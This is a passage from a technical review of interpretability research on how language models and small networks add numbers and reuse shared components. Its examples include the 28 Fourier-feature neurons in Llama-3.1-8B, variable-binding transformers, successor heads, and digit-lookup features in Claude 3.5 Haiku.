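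Theoretical work on small networks supports this argument. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives an exact solution for a simple network, with phases chosen so that the waves reinforce each other only at the correct answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) assigns each neuron two random phases, one per input, and an output phase equal to their sum. It proves that the probability of a correct answer then approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof uses ReLU, a simpler activation function that replaces negative values with zero.

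He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied what networks learn when nobody sets the phases. They trained networks with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, and found that each neuron had learned one frequency and that the phases within each frequency were spread almost uniformly. When they replaced ReLU after training with $x^2$ or the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100%, but with $x$ or $x^3$ it fell to about 4%, the level expected from guessing. Neither $x$ nor $x^3$, applied to $\cos x + \cos y$, produces a $\cos x\cos y$ term.

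The cancellation in these networks is incomplete. Their neurons add the two inputs before squaring, so each input also gets multiplied by itself. He et al. show that this leaves false peaks at twice each input, half as high as the correct peak. For 6 + 8, the false peaks would be at 12 and 16. A gated neuron that reads a different input on each side never multiplies an input by itself, so it avoids them.

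The module described so far is idealised. With SiLU, the gate is close to zero for negative inputs, so it passes only about half of the product. Pairing each neuron with one that has the opposite gate and the opposite writing direction restores the full product exactly, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-z) = z$. This takes eight neurons per circle. The circle of period 2 needs only two, because whole numbers sit at 0 or 180 degrees, where the sine is zero. Llama does have two neurons for period 2, but it has six for period 5, and many of its neurons read both inputs on both sides.

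### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the answer. They had already used distributed alignment search to find the subspace that holds the sum for each task. For each neuron they measured how much of its writing direction $d$ lies inside that subspace, described by the matrix $R$:

$$\omega(d) = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means the neuron writes entirely inside the subspace, and 0 means it writes entirely outside. A random direction would score about 0.06 for addition, since the subspace has 16 of the 4,096 dimensions. They set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, from the distribution of the addition scores. This gave 28 of the roughly 14,000 neurons in the layer's MLP, or about 0.2%.

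The same threshold selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All were among the 28 selected for addition except one hours neuron, which the researchers left out. Scores across the whole layer were also strongly correlated between every pair of tasks, at 0.70 or more. This is good evidence of overlap, because the search for each subspace used only prompts from its own task.

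The selection used only the direction in which each neuron writes, so it didn't guarantee anything about when the neurons are active. Feucht and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over all the prompts with the same sum and found that it rises and falls in regular waves as the sum increases. The 28 neurons fall into separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each cluster writes to the circle with the same period. All the neurons that months and weekdays don't use have longer periods, and the two with a period of 100 matter only for addition. This makes sense because the sums reach only 36 for months and 21 for weekdays, but 200 for addition.

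The activity patterns carry over between tasks. Neuron 8409, which has a period of 10, has a negative reading on its up side for "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". In all three, the numbers being added end in 6 and 7.

Some neurons come close to the idealised design. In the hours task, the gate of neuron 8887 fires when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00. Its up side fires when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five, as six and eleven do. Feucht and colleagues call neurons like this "split" and neurons that respond to both inputs on both sides "mixed". They classified 17 of the 28 as split in the hours task. Their test requires each side to favour one input by at least 50%. As they state it, the test doesn't require the two sides to favour different inputs, so fewer than 17 neurons may multiply one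 input by the other.

In plain addition, all 28 neurons are mixed, which is consistent with the difficulty of patching the two numbers of a sum separately. The simple description of one input on each side therefore applies best to the cyclic tasks, although the model probably developed an adder for ordinary arithmetic.

The two neurons with a period of 2 track whether the answer is odd or even. Neuron 10297 fires when the question adds an even and an odd number, and neuron 1712 fires only when both are even. Their writing directions are nearly identical within the answer subspace, but neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so the two push the stream in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues set both to zero in the months task, the model's probability moved from the right month to its neighbours. The model still produced the approximate answer but distinguished less well between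 odd and even answers, as expected after losing the smallest circle.

On each of the larger circles, several neurons contribute to the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", Feucht and colleagues drew each neuron's contribution as an arrow on the circle for its period. On the circles for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the arrows add up to one that points close to the position of 22. When the offset stayed fixed and the starting hour changed, the combined arrow of the six neurons with a period of 5 turned roughly as correct addition requires.

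### Removing the neurons

To see how much the model depends on these neurons, Feucht and colleagues set all 28 to zero. They then set all the other neurons in layer 18's MLP to zero instead, and in a third test they reversed the signs of the 28.

| Task | Offsets | Intact model | Only the 28 | Without the 28 | Signs reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | One cycle | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
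| Weekdays | Two cycles | 68.4% | 58.2% | 28.6% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| Months | One cycle | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Months | Two cycles | 64.9% | 70.8% | 23.6% | 16.3% | 8.3% |
| Hours | One cycle | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Hours | Two cycles | 69.2% | 51.7% | 29.8% | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Addition | – | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The lower row for each cyclic task seems to cover the full range of offsets, although the published table labels it as offsets in the second cycle only. The unrounded figure for months, 64.93%, is 187 out of 288 questions, and no whole number out of 144 gives that percentage.

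Without the 28 neurons, accuracy on addition falls from about 95% to 24%, and all three cyclic tasks lose roughly half their accuracy or more. With only those 28 neurons, the model keeps most of its accuracy, and it does slightly better than the intact model on the full set of months questions. The 28 neurons therefore account for most of what layer 18's MLP contributes to these tasks, though the published results don't include a test that removes 28 other neurons for comparison.

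They don't account for the whole calculation. In the "only the 28" condition, the other 31 layers still work normally. Without the 28, the model still answers about a quarter of the additions correctly, far more than it would by guessing, so other parts of the network must also help produce sums.

With only the 28 neurons, accuracy drops mostly on additions where both numbers are large. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. Those neurons would matter most for these additions, because the small circles determine the last digit but not the tens.

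Reversing the signs does more damage than removing the neurons. Removal takes away the information on the circles, but reversal moves each answer to the opposite side, so the later layers receive a clear signal for a wrong number. On the circle of period 10, for example, a last digit of 4 becomes a 9.

The 28 neurons also matter when the question is worded differently. For "Today is Friday. In three days, what day will it be?", removing them cuts accuracy from 95% to 50%, and keeping only them raises it to 98%. On a question about the time of a flight, the intact model gets 39% right. Keeping only the 28 neurons lowers this to 20%, and removing them lowers it to 23%, so other neurons in the layer seem to matter just as much for that wording.

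### Steering months with circles from addition

The ablations show that the model needs these neurons, but not that the later layers use the circles. To investigate this, Feucht and colleagues used plain addition only and trained two probes for every period from 1 to 150, to predict the sine and cosine of the sum's angle from the residual stream at the last position. The probes worked well at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Above 20, the signal was strong but spread over many neighbouring periods. The researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because these suit a base-10 number system.

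Without any further training, the same probes showed circles in the activations for months, weekdays and hours. The researchers then used the probes to change the model's answers. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7 (3 + 4), so the right answer is July. If the circles control the answer, changing the sum to 6 should make the model say June.

To move the sum to a new value $n'$, they read the two coordinates $\hat s$ and $\hat c$ of the current point on a circle, along with its distance $r$ from the centre. They then replaced the point with one at the angle for $n'$:

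$$\tilde h = h + \big(\alpha r\sin\theta_T(n') - \hat s\big)\hat w_{\sin} + \big(\alpha r\cos\theta_T(n') - \hat c\big)\hat w_{\cos}.$$

Here $\hat w_{\sin}$ and $\hat w_{\cos}$ are the probe directions, and $\alpha$ enlarges the circle. They did this for several circles at once, using every period except 100 for months and hours, and periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays.

On average, the model's answers followed the target in all four tasks, although this required enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size. Results varied a lot between prompts. Steering mostly failed on "three months after January" but worked well for most targets on "seven months after January". Even so, directions learned only from sums are unlikely to pick out the right month by accident.

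Weekday steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0, and Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. In the patching experiments, the best numbering had Monday as 5, which makes Saturday 10. These may be the same numbering, because the weekday steering used only periods 2, 5 and 10, and 0 and 10 are the same point on those circles. The targets 0 to 6 therefore fall on the same points as 10 to 16, which run from Saturday to Friday if Monday is 5.

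### Rival accounts of how language models add

The idea that language models add by rotation is older than the work on months. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers up to 99 in three models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They described each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines circles with a straight line:

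$$\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Researchers tested this by replacing the model's activations with the values that the helix predicts. In GPT-J, a nine-parameter helix for the sum preserved the answer better at some layers than a 27-dimensional summary of the activations did.

In their account, GPT-J spreads the addition over several layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. If Llama also spreads the addition over several layers, this could be why it still gets a quarter of the sums right without the 28 neurons.

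Kantamneni and Tegmark called this the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles. They also found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, and suggested that Llama's gated MLPs might be the reason. The 28 neurons partly explain how the angles are combined, since their gates provide a natural way to multiply. The split neurons are the best evidence for this step. It is still unclear how the products combine for the mixed neurons, which include all 28 in ordinary addition.

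Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that models have no general method for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics". They studied all four basic operations in Llama 3 8B and three other models. About 200 neurons per operation in each layer of the second half of Llama 3 8B were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The researchers sorted these neurons by the simple rules the neurons seemed to follow. Some respond when an input is in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number, and others when the result does. One neuron, for example, raises the probability of answers between 150 and 180 in subtractions whose result is in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one such rule.

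They then removed all the neurons of one type and compared accuracy on prompts that those neurons' rule covers with accuracy on prompts that it doesn't. Accuracy fell more on the prompts the rule covers, by an average of 29 points from 95%. The model still answered many of these correctly because each one draws on several rules. Removing neurons from all the rules that applied to a prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that didn't apply.

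The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neuron 8887 responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 after division by five. Nikankin and colleagues would count this as a remainder rule, and Feucht and colleagues count it as one part of a rotation on the circle of period 5. A range rule can also be part of a large circle, since a wave with a period of 100 stays positive for 50 numbers in a row. The prompts also covered different ranges. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000, where a model must also represent the hundreds, which circles with periods up to 100 can't do. Their 16 layers also include those that convert the sum into an answer, so some of the rules they found may belong to that step and not to the addition.

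Researchers still disagree somewhat over how systematic the method is. A rotation covers every pair of inputs with the same few neurons, while a collection of separate rules could leave gaps. In layer 18, 28 neurons can preserve 86% of the additions, which favours a systematic method, at least in that layer. Nikankin and colleagues looked for gaps and found that the prompts Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. An imprecise rotation could fail in the same way.

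Both papers also agree that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues regard them as one part of a larger set of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that, for multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5, the helix works less well than a generic summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions.

### Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

Circles of this kind are common, even in systems that can't add. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the vectors that different systems assign to the numbers from 0 to 999. They found strong repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including several that are not transformers, and in older word embeddings. The same periods appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text.

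A pattern like this doesn't guarantee that a network can use it. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the stronger pattern at period 10. Yet a simple probe trained to read a number's last digit scored 85 on the transformer's vectors and no better than guessing on the LSTM's, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The average vectors for the ten last digits differed in both networks, but in the LSTM the vectors for numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the groups overlapped.

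Without the steering and ablation experiments, the number circles in Llama would be weak evidence of how it adds, and the same is true of the circle of months.

The periods seem to come from the base in which people write numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on additions written in base 10, probes could perfectly read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. With base 15, probes could read the remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In a transformer trained on ordinary text, probes for the remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 performed close to chance.

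A model that learns its number circles from base-10 text is unlikely to develop one with a period of 7 or 12. This fits Llama's poor performance when asked explicitly for remainders after division by those numbers. It also suggests why the model computes 14 as an intermediate step in the months question, since a base-10 adder can supply only the plain total.

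## Do networks trained from scratch reuse a module or build copies?

Llama-3.1-8B seems to reuse its adder for months, weekdays and hours. Finding out why it learned to do this is hard, because its training text mixes arithmetic and calendars in many ways. Researchers who train a small network from scratch choose every example, so they can leave out particular combinations, and they know in advance which operation the tasks share.

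### A small transformer that adds numbers and variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, with problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?", where the answer is 36. Each number in the sum can appear directly or as one of 12 variables, whose value is given earlier in the sequence. The network has to look up variables and add, and it could use one adder or several.

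Each layer has a single attention head, and only the second layer has an MLP. Exoo and colleagues left out the first layer's MLP because the task didn't need it.

The training data left out about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers in every form. If it left out 1 + 3, it also left out c + 3 with c = 1 and 1 + c with c = 3. It also kept certain variables out of one position in the sum, so it might include 14 + b but never b + 14. After training, the network got 99.4% of the left-out pairs right and 99.6% of the sums with variables in new positions.

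The trained network handles a problem like "c=3, f=17, c+4" in four steps:

1. In layer 1, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it and picks up its name as a label. The 3 now carries the label c.
2. In the same layer, the equals sign at the end attends to the two places in the sum and picks up the label c.
3. In layer 2, the equals sign attends to the number with the matching label, which is 3, and to the plain number 4.
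4. The MLP adds 3 and 4.

The lookup is a variant of an induction head, a common transformer mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what followed it. The MLP adds numbers using sine and cosine waves, as networks trained only on modular addition do.

If there is one adder, the MLP should receive the same input however the sequence presents the numbers. Exoo and colleagues compared the residual stream just before the MLP in sequences with the same addition, such as "b=3, b+4" and "3+4". The vectors were very similar, unlike those from sequences with different additions. An MLP always gives the same output for the same input, so this is strong evidence that the network uses the same adder for variables and plain numbers.

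They also tested the adder in isolation. They added the vectors that layer 2 would deliver for two numbers and passed the sum through the MLP, without any sequence. The answer was right for all but two pairs, an accuracy of 99.94%.

The design makes sharing easier than it is in Llama. The network has only one MLP, so it would have had to build a second adder from other neurons in the same layer. A variable's value also appears in the sequence as an ordinary number, so the network only has to fetch it, whereas Llama has to convert August to 8. The detailed analysis covers a single training run. Exoo and colleagues expect other runs to behave the same way, and a second run's accuracy curves show similar jumps at different times.

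### How the network learned to reuse the adder

The network learned in three phases. In roughly the first 5,000 steps, it learned to add plain numbers almost perfectly but only began to label numbers with their variables. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, its accuracy on sums with variables jumped, just as the attention patterns for looking up variables appeared. Between steps 14,500 and 16,000, it learned to handle variables in places where they had never appeared. Before then, most of the remaining errors came from the variable b in second place, which received too little attention. In the second run, the same problem occurred with the variable k in first place.

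Reuse also depended on the mix of training data. Exoo and colleagues varied the mix and trained each network for 30,000 steps. The networks learned to add all plain numbers only if training covered at least about a quarter of the pairs of numbers, and to add any two variables only if training included at least one variable problem for every five plain sums.

A theorem in the same paper suggests why training would connect variables to an adder that already exists. It covers a simplified model in which the adder and the labels are in place from the start, and layer 2 attends mostly to the plain number in the sum. Consider "c=3, c+4". The equals sign gives a large share of its attention, $\rho_1$, to the 4, and a small share, $\rho_2$, to the 3. The theorem's adder squares its input, so it scores the possible answers as follows:

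$$\text{score}(7) = 2\rho_1\rho_2, \qquad \text{score}(8) = \rho_1^2, \qquad \text{score}(6) = \rho_2^2.$$

If $\rho_1$ is 0.8 and $\rho_2$ is 0.05, the right answer, 7, scores 0.08, and 8, which is 4 + 4, scores 0.64. But because the adder already receives the 4, a little more attention to the 3 raises the score of 7 quickly, so training strengthens attention to the 3. The wrong answers 8 and 6 have no effect on average, because over random numbers they are right no more often than any other answer.

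The numbers and positions change from one sequence to the next, but the number that the network needs always has the same label as the equals sign. One training step therefore changes the matrix that controls attention by approximately

$$\Delta W = \sum_v u_v\,(u_v + p)^{\top},$$

where $u_v$ is the label of variable $v$ and $p$ marks the position of the equals sign. If the sum contains c, this raises the attention score of a number labelled c by 2 and that of a number with any other label by 1. The extra 1 arises because the theorem's sequences contain only one assignment, so attending to any labelled number works. Exoo and colleagues expect training on several assignments to weaken it.

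The theorem requires many more numbers and positions than variables. The trained network had 59 numbers, 16 positions and 12 variables, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that this term dominates there. The network did satisfy the theorem's assumption that the adder comes first, since it learned to add before it learned to look up variables.

### The same sum through two sets of weights

Six years earlier, Csordás and colleagues had found the opposite in an even simpler task. Their networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Although each number had its own input units and each sum had its own output units, one adder could have computed both sums.

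After training, the researchers froze the network and, for each sum, learned a mask that keeps or removes individual weights. A penalty made each mask remove every weight that its sum could do without. They then reversed each mask, removing only the weights that its sum needed, and tested the network on both sums. The intact networks scored 100%, and guessing would score 1%.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
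|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition twice. The feedforward network received only one pair at a time, so it never needed two adders at once.

To check whether their method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other. Both pairs then reached the hidden layers in the same form, and the masks showed that the two sums shared almost all the hidden weights. One adder was therefore enough, but the network hadn't learned to convert both pairs to a common format. The researchers suggest that this conversion is hard to learn because the same weights must both move the data and transform it.

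In a related experiment, the networks had to add or multiply, using the same input and output units for both operations. The two operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the data enters and leaves the network than on whether the operation is the same.

The masks may exaggerate the separation somewhat. When the researchers removed a sum's weights from the hidden layers only, the network still got about 90% on both sums. They couldn't explain this result, but the network seems to have contained several overlapping ways to add, and each mask isolated one that was sufficient.

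Three differences might explain why Exoo and colleagues found reuse and Csordás and colleagues did not. The first is the format of the inputs. A transformer gives the number 17 the same vector wherever it appears, and attention can bring it to the same position each time, but in the double-addition task 17 has separate input weights for a and c. Csordás and colleagues doubted that attention would solve the problem in general, but thought it might help if the modules' inputs and outputs overlapped and each step performed one function. The network in *Assign and Add* meets both conditions.

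The training data may also matter. Exoo and colleagues included sums like c + 4, which mix a looked-up number with a plain one, so the adder had to accept both in a compatible form. In the double-addition task, a is never added to c. Nobody appears to have tested whether mixed sums would lead that network to share one adder.

The last difference is network size. Csordás and colleagues used large networks and found that smaller ones shared more. They also trained a network on a series of image tasks, each with the pixels in a different order. The network reused little of what it had learned until it ran out of free weights.

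Training several operations together can produce partial reuse. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), a network that learned x² + y² alongside addition and multiplication in shared layers picked up the wave frequency that the addition task used, while a network that learned only x² + y² did not.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a network to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same inputs, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. With the penalty, the last hidden layer divided into parts that each served few tasks, while the first hidden layer stayed mostly shared across tasks. The researchers could extract these parts and connect them in a new way to reproduce a composite calculation without retraining. The parts are therefore reusable in principle,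 although the researchers recombined them and the network did not do so itself.

### Shared memory in recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates the same units repeatedly, so it can use the same mechanisms at different moments and for different tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained such networks simultaneously on 15 tasks modelled on tests that neuroscientists give to people and animals. In one task, the network receives a direction as input, retains it after the input ends, and responds in that direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. A separate input indicates which task to perform.

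Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that don't change while the inputs stay the same. The networks remember a direction using a ring of fixed points, with one place on the ring for each direction. The researchers call a structure like this a dynamical motif.

One test of whether two tasks share a motif was to change the task input gradually from one task to the other and follow the relevant fixed points. Between tasks that require remembering a direction, the ring of fixed points moved smoothly, so the same ring seems to serve both. Between a task with a delayed response in the opposite direction and one with an immediate response in the same direction, the relevant fixed point jumped. A jump is weaker evidence of separate motifs than smooth movement is of a shared one, because a different path between the two inputs might have been smooth.

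One pair of tasks resembles the double-addition experiment. In both tasks, the network weighs evidence about a direction and remembers the result, but the relevant signal arrives through different input units in each. The network had a separate group of units for each signal and stored both results on the same ring. Setting the units for one signal to zero damaged the task that used that signal and left the other nearly intact. The two tasks share output units, though, while the two sums had separate ones.

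The networks still shared motifs when they were almost ten times larger and free of noise, so a lack of space doesn't explain the sharing here.

Reuse also made new tasks easier to learn. Driscoll and colleagues first trained networks on other tasks, then froze all the weights and trained only the input for a new task, which was to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. Networks already trained on one task with opposite responses and another with memory learned the new task about as fast as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not been trained on opposite responses learned it slowly and unreliably.

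Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, used another method to examine a network trained on the same 15 tasks. He calculated how a small change in the network's activity at one moment would affect its activity later, and compared these effects between tasks. A pair of task stages that share a motif scored as more similar than a pair that don't about 92% of the time. Comparing activity alone gave 85%, and a version of Driscoll and colleagues' own measure gave 94%. This isn't fully independent confirmation of the earlier work, because the motifs found there served as the reference.

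Hazelden also found a case that fits less well. Driscoll and colleagues had found that the two tasks that require remembering a category share fixed points. Yet these tasks can respond to nudges with almost the same strength but in very different directions.

### Facts that a network looks up twice

These experiments require one addition per problem, but some questions, such as "When was Barack's wife born?", need the same operation twice in a row. Johnston and colleagues concluded that transformers learn each fact twice for such questions.

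*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) shows a drawback of building copies. The transformers learned each fact individually but saw two-step questions about only 95% of the facts. After very long training, they could answer new two-step questions about those facts, but they still failed on questions that combined facts from the other 5%.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, closed this gap by changing only the training data. They added a second version of each individual fact, with a placeholder token that moves the relation, such as "born in", to the position it would have in the second step of a question. An eight-layer transformer then learned to answer two-step questions about the remaining 5% of facts, where its accuracy had been close to zero.

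They removed parts of the new data to see which were necessary:

- When only the remaining 5% of facts had the new format, the network still failed on them.
- When only some of those facts had it, the network succeeded on some of the questions.
- When the training data had no two-step questions, the network failed on all two-step questions.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the familiar facts connect the two-step rule to the new format, which then carries the rule over to the other facts. Mixed sums may play a similar role in *Assign and Add*. But the network probably still stores two copies of each fact. The new format places the relation where the later layers use it, which would help them learn their own copy.

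Designers can keep a network from building copies by making it run the same layers twice. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) found that using the same weights in every layer improved accuracy on new combinations for nearly every model tested. On one benchmark of commands such as copying and reversing, a transformer with shared weights scored 0.83 on new combinations, while a much larger one without shared weights scored 0.72.

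Even when a network is forced to reuse a component, the component works less well if its inputs are not in a common format. *DiscoLoop* (2026) trained a transformer that runs the same layers twice on two-step questions. The transformer learned all the training questions and used the second pass for the second step, but it generalised imperfectly. The layers receive clean token vectors on the first pass and their own output on the second. That output only loosely resembled the token vectors, with a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical directions.

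### Skills that interfere

In *Assign and Add*, the network learned one operation and then a way to supply it with new inputs. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) found that small transformers often learn the parts of a task in a much less orderly way. Transformers trained to add four numbers of up to three digits learned the highest digit of the answer first and the lowest last, the reverse of the order in which people carry digits. This happened even when the network had to write the lowest digit first.

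Learning several skills at once led to errors when a network sorted four numbers. The network learned early to compare the numbers' lengths, then learned to compare all the digit places at the same time. It sometimes mixed digits from different numbers. For example, when sorting 6589 and 6682, it might output 6582 and 6689, swapping their last digits. It made these errors on 6.6% of problems where two digit places implied opposite orders, and on 3.6% of problems where they implied the same order.

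Larger networks of up to 100 million parameters and a pretrained model with about a billion also learned to add from the highest digit down. Training the networks to write out intermediate steps changed the order, but not to the one people use. Zhao and colleagues also tested ten open language models on word problems with extra items to add. All became less accurate as the number of items grew, and they often left out an item or counted one twice.

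These experiments measured only the networks' answers, so they can't show whether the skills shared any components. A network could learn digits in an unusual order and still use one adder for all of them. The sorting errors are more relevant to shared modules because they suggest that the network doesn't always apply its separate comparisons to whole numbers.

The training method may also encourage disorganised solutions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One evolved through an open-ended process, and the other learned the picture by gradient descent. The evolved network had a nearly unified internal structure, while the other spread the picture's features across fragmented and entangled parts.

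## Which other operations are shared inside language models?

Besides the adder in Llama-3.1-8B, researchers have found components that find the next item in a sequence, add the final digits of two numbers, pick matching items from a list, or represent the task that a prompt asks for. For the Llama adder, patching gave evidence for every step: the months reach the module as numbers, the module adds, and later layers turn the sum back into a month. For the other operations, there is good evidence that one component works in many contexts, but researchers have only partly traced how the model converts inputs and outputs.

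### Finding the next item in a sequence

The simplest calendar questions ask for the next day or month, which means adding one. Gould, Ho and colleagues found that two attention heads are mainly responsible for how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes sentences such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9, counting from zero) is the only head whose output ranks the right day above the other six for every prompt. Head 10.3 copies the day already in the sentence.

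They then removed most of the model to see how little of it the task required. They passed the day's vector through the first layer's MLP and sent the result straight to the two heads, whose attention they fixed on the day. They also kept the MLP of layer 9, which seems to weaken the copied day. This small circuit completed all seven sentences correctly. Head 9.1 therefore needs hardly any context to turn Monday into Tuesday, although seven prompts is a very small test.

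Gould and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Successor Heads* (2023), extended the work to larger models and eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, weekdays and months. Its test applies only an attention head's writing step to a token, as if the head attended to that token alone, and checks whether the output favours the next item in the sequence. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens.

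The inputs to these heads seem to share a format. Part of a token's vector encodes its place in the sequence, in a similar way for different kinds of sequence. This part includes features for the last digit of that place, so February and December, the second and twelfth months, would share a last-digit feature. A probe for the last digit was right on 94 of 102 new tokens. When the researchers edited the last-digit features directly, the head's output changed to match in 89% of tests on the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% of tests on months, but the edits failed on days and letters.

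This resembles the circle of period 10 in Llama, which also records the last digit. Weekdays were awkward in Llama too, because patching from addition worked only with an unusual numbering of the days. In both models, the shared format seems to come from base-10 numbers and to fit months better than days.

It is less clear how the result is converted back into a day or month. On the original account, a successor head turns Monday directly into Tuesday, with no separate step that turns a number into a day. But *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found that head 9.1, which handled numbers well, did not output the next month when given a month. It passed the test for 87% of the numerals from 1 to 97 and 91% of number words, while the average head passed for about 3%. Given a month, it was the only head that output the next rank, which for February would be "third". If this is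 right, the head adds one in a number format, and some other component has to turn the rank into a month. This finding comes from one head in a small model, and it doesn't fit easily with Gould and colleagues' report that their findings extend to months.

*Successor Heads* found a successor head that also helps with acronyms and with choosing a number greater than a given one.

More recent work casts doubt on how widely models rely on heads of this kind. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave three models with about a billion active parameters 118 sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers, and asked for the next item. In each model, Xu chose the five heads that attended most strongly to the current item, as successor heads should, and replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, Xu repeated this ten times with random heads from the same layers.

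| Model | Intact accuracy | Change without the five chosen heads | Average change without five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38 points | −21 points |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −81 points | −58 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | −2 points | −21 points |

In OLMo, all five chosen heads were in the first layer, which processes the raw tokens, so removing almost any five heads there does great damage. In OLMoE, removing the chosen heads had little effect, while removing eight heads that attend to the previous token cut accuracy by 58 points. Pythia's top candidate also attended mostly to the previous item.

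Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, whereas *Successor Heads* selected them by their outputs, so the three models may contain successor heads that Xu's method missed. Still, the results show that a head with the expected attention pattern may contribute little to the task, and that models of similar size can complete the same sequences in different ways.

### Adding final digits in unexpected places

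The single arithmetic component found in the widest range of contexts is in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs. This network has 30 million features in place of neurons. Features are units that are rarely active and often have a recognisable meaning. The researchers traced which features influence which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by changing features in the original model. The imitation is incomplete, and they estimate that tracing gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try.

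Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel pathways for the sum 36 + 59. One estimates the total as near 92 by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60". The other computes only the last digit, but exactly. It contains a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, in either order, and this feature leads to features for totals ending in 5. Together the two pathways give 95. The researchers call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table feature, because the model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits.

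This differs from the rotations in Llama's 28 neurons, although the circle of period 10 there also supplies the last digit. The method may explain part of the difference, since rarely active features are more likely to look like entries in a table than like waves.

The researchers then looked at other texts in which the feature for 6 and 9 was active, and many had no visible sum:

- A table of astronomical measurements listed the start and end of each observation. One began at minute 6, and the earlier ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45.
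- In a business table, costs rose by nearly $9,000 from one row to the next.
- A list of academic references cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the next item was the year.

The reference involves addition that is not written out. The first volume of *Polymer* appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers traced this prediction, they found five features they recognised from plain sums. Two other groups of features represented when the journal was founded, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in years ending in 0.

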